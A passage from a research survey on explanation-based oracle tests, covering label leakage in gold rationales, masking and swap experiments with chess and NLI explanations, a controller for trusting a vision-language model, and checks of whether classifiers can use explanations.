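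*A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses these rationales to decide when to trust a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B. For each question, a controller lets the model answer directly, makes it describe the picture first, passes the question to a larger model, or abstains. The aim is a low average loss. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, a claim that the picture doesn't support adds up to 1 more, and each action other than abstaining adds a small amount.

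The gold-rationale controller checks whether any content word of the model's direct answer appears in any of the three rationales. If one does, it keeps the answer. Otherwise it assigns the question to one of four clusters of similar questions and takes the action that worked best for that cluster in training.

| Controller | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0.414 |
| Chooses an action by cluster | 0.390 |
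| Best learned controller without rationales | 0.381 |
| Learned controller with statistics on word overlap with the rationales | 0.374 |
| Word match with the rationales, then clusters | 0.355 |

The words matched for 806 of the 1,145 questions, and the direct answer was right for 94.4% of these, compared with 56.0% of the rest. So about 80% of the model's correct answers shared a word with a gold rationale. The improvement in loss is small partly because a match can only confirm the model's answer, and this controller does not search the rationales for the right answer when the model is wrong.

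The researchers call the rationales an "answer-derived" channel because the workers wrote them to justify a known answer. They left this result out of their comparison of usable systems because a deployed system would not have such rationales for a new question. The experiment measures loss instead of accuracy, so it gives no headroom figure to compare with those for e-SNLI or CoS-E.

### Stricter oracles

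An oracle that removes the writer's knowledge of the label would use explanations from people who had not seen it. The workers who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI, CoS-E, ECQA and A-OKVQA all knew the answer, so this test would need new annotations, and none of these papers includes it. The SNLI figures allow a guess at the result. One person's label matches the consensus 89.0% of the time. Suppose people explained their own labels, and the 2018 classifier read these explanations as well as it read gold ones, picking the right label 96.8% of the time when the explanation supported it and 1.6% of the time when it did not. Its accuracy would be

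0.890 × 0.968 + 0.110 × 0.016 ≈ 0.863.

An accuracy of 86.3% is 2.3 points above the baseline of 84.0%, whereas the gold explanations gave a headroom of 12.8 points. RoBERTa already scores 91.5% from the sentence pairs, so it would have nothing to gain. Researchers have also tried a version of this oracle with machine-written explanations. In the fact-checking experiment, most of the gain disappeared when GPT-4o had to guess the label before explaining it.

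Masking the answer is easier, and several groups have done it. On CoS-E, Rajani and colleagues' word filter left only 3.8 points of the gain. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) applied a mask to chess. GPT-4.1 mini chose a move in an endgame puzzle and explained it, and a second model tried to recover that move from the position and the explanation. The table covers 50 puzzles with three styles of explanation.

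| What the second model reads | Llama 3.3 70B, move recovered (%) | Qwen3 32B, move recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0 | 73.7 |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Position and another puzzle's explanation | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Masking removed nearly all of the benefit. Part of the drop occurred because Llama returned a readable move for only 44% of the masked explanations, compared with 88% of the full ones. But even among readable replies, it recovered the explained move about 77% of the time with the full text and 17% with the mask. These are also not gold explanations, because the explained move was usually wrong. With the full text, Llama found the puzzle's correct move only 11% of the time.

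Masking can also remove too much or too little. It is hard to explain a chess move without mentioning squares, so a mask that hides squares removes reasons along with the answer. In Zaninello and colleagues' study, masking removed too little, because a reader could often fill in the missing word. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) leaves the text unedited. A second model reads the beginning of a reasoning trace, and its success is not counted if a detector finds the answer in that part.

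A simpler check is to count how often gold explanations contain the label. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for the opioid posts and finds words that refer to the label in only 5.6% of the expert test set and 8% of the other test set. Gold spans still raised accuracy, so they evidently helped without naming the category. But a word count can't detect the influence of the annotator, who had a category in mind when choosing which part of the post to mark.

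Swapping explanations between items with the same label separates the form of an explanation from its content. If the classifier does equally well on a neutral pair when given the explanation of another neutral pair, it has learned only the label from the text. The tests on NILE and FLamE swapped generated explanations. Swapping gold ones would show directly how much of the headroom comes from the label. The test suits tasks with a fixed set of labels, but not commonsense questions, because each has its own answers. The swapped text may also lower accuracy itself. In Parfenova's study, another model, Qwen2.5 32B, ranked the correct move among its top three for 42% of puzzles from the position alone, but for only 26% when it also read a brief explanation of a different puzzle. If the swapped text distracts the classifier, the gap between real and swapped explanations overstates the value of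 the content.

Another design uses no human text. The explainer writes several explanations without seeing the label, and an item counts as correct if any of them leads the classifier to the right answer. Every explanation is therefore one the system could produce. However, picking the best explanation requires the label, so the result needs to be compared with that from the same number of irrelevant explanations. The "oracle voting" that Hu and colleagues used on fake news comes closest to this design, and random guesses would have scored nearly as well there.

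### Testing whether the classifier can read

Gold explanations that leak the answer are still useful for finding faults in a classifier, because one that can't benefit from an explanation containing the answer won't benefit from a better explainer either. In Sun and colleagues' results, a T5 that had never trained on explanations scored 57.0% on the five-choice questions alone and 46.1% when it also received the human CoS-E explanations, although half of these leak the answer. On QuaRTz, adding the human statements lowered its accuracy from 70.9% to 38.3%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

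Training with explanations for 5% of the questions, fewer than 500 in all, was enough to fix the fault, and T5 then scored 72.5% with the CoS-E explanations. The classifier had not learned to use explanations before this training, but a researcher who saw only the first result might have blamed the explanations themselves.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The T5 that scored 97.8% on ECQA had learned to rely on the order of the sentences, and the controller on A-OKVQA only matched words. A simple control is to give the classifier the bare label in place of the explanation. On StrategyQA, the evaluator without leakage control scored 0.673 both with the answer alone and with the answer and the human facts, so the facts did not improve its score once it had the answer.
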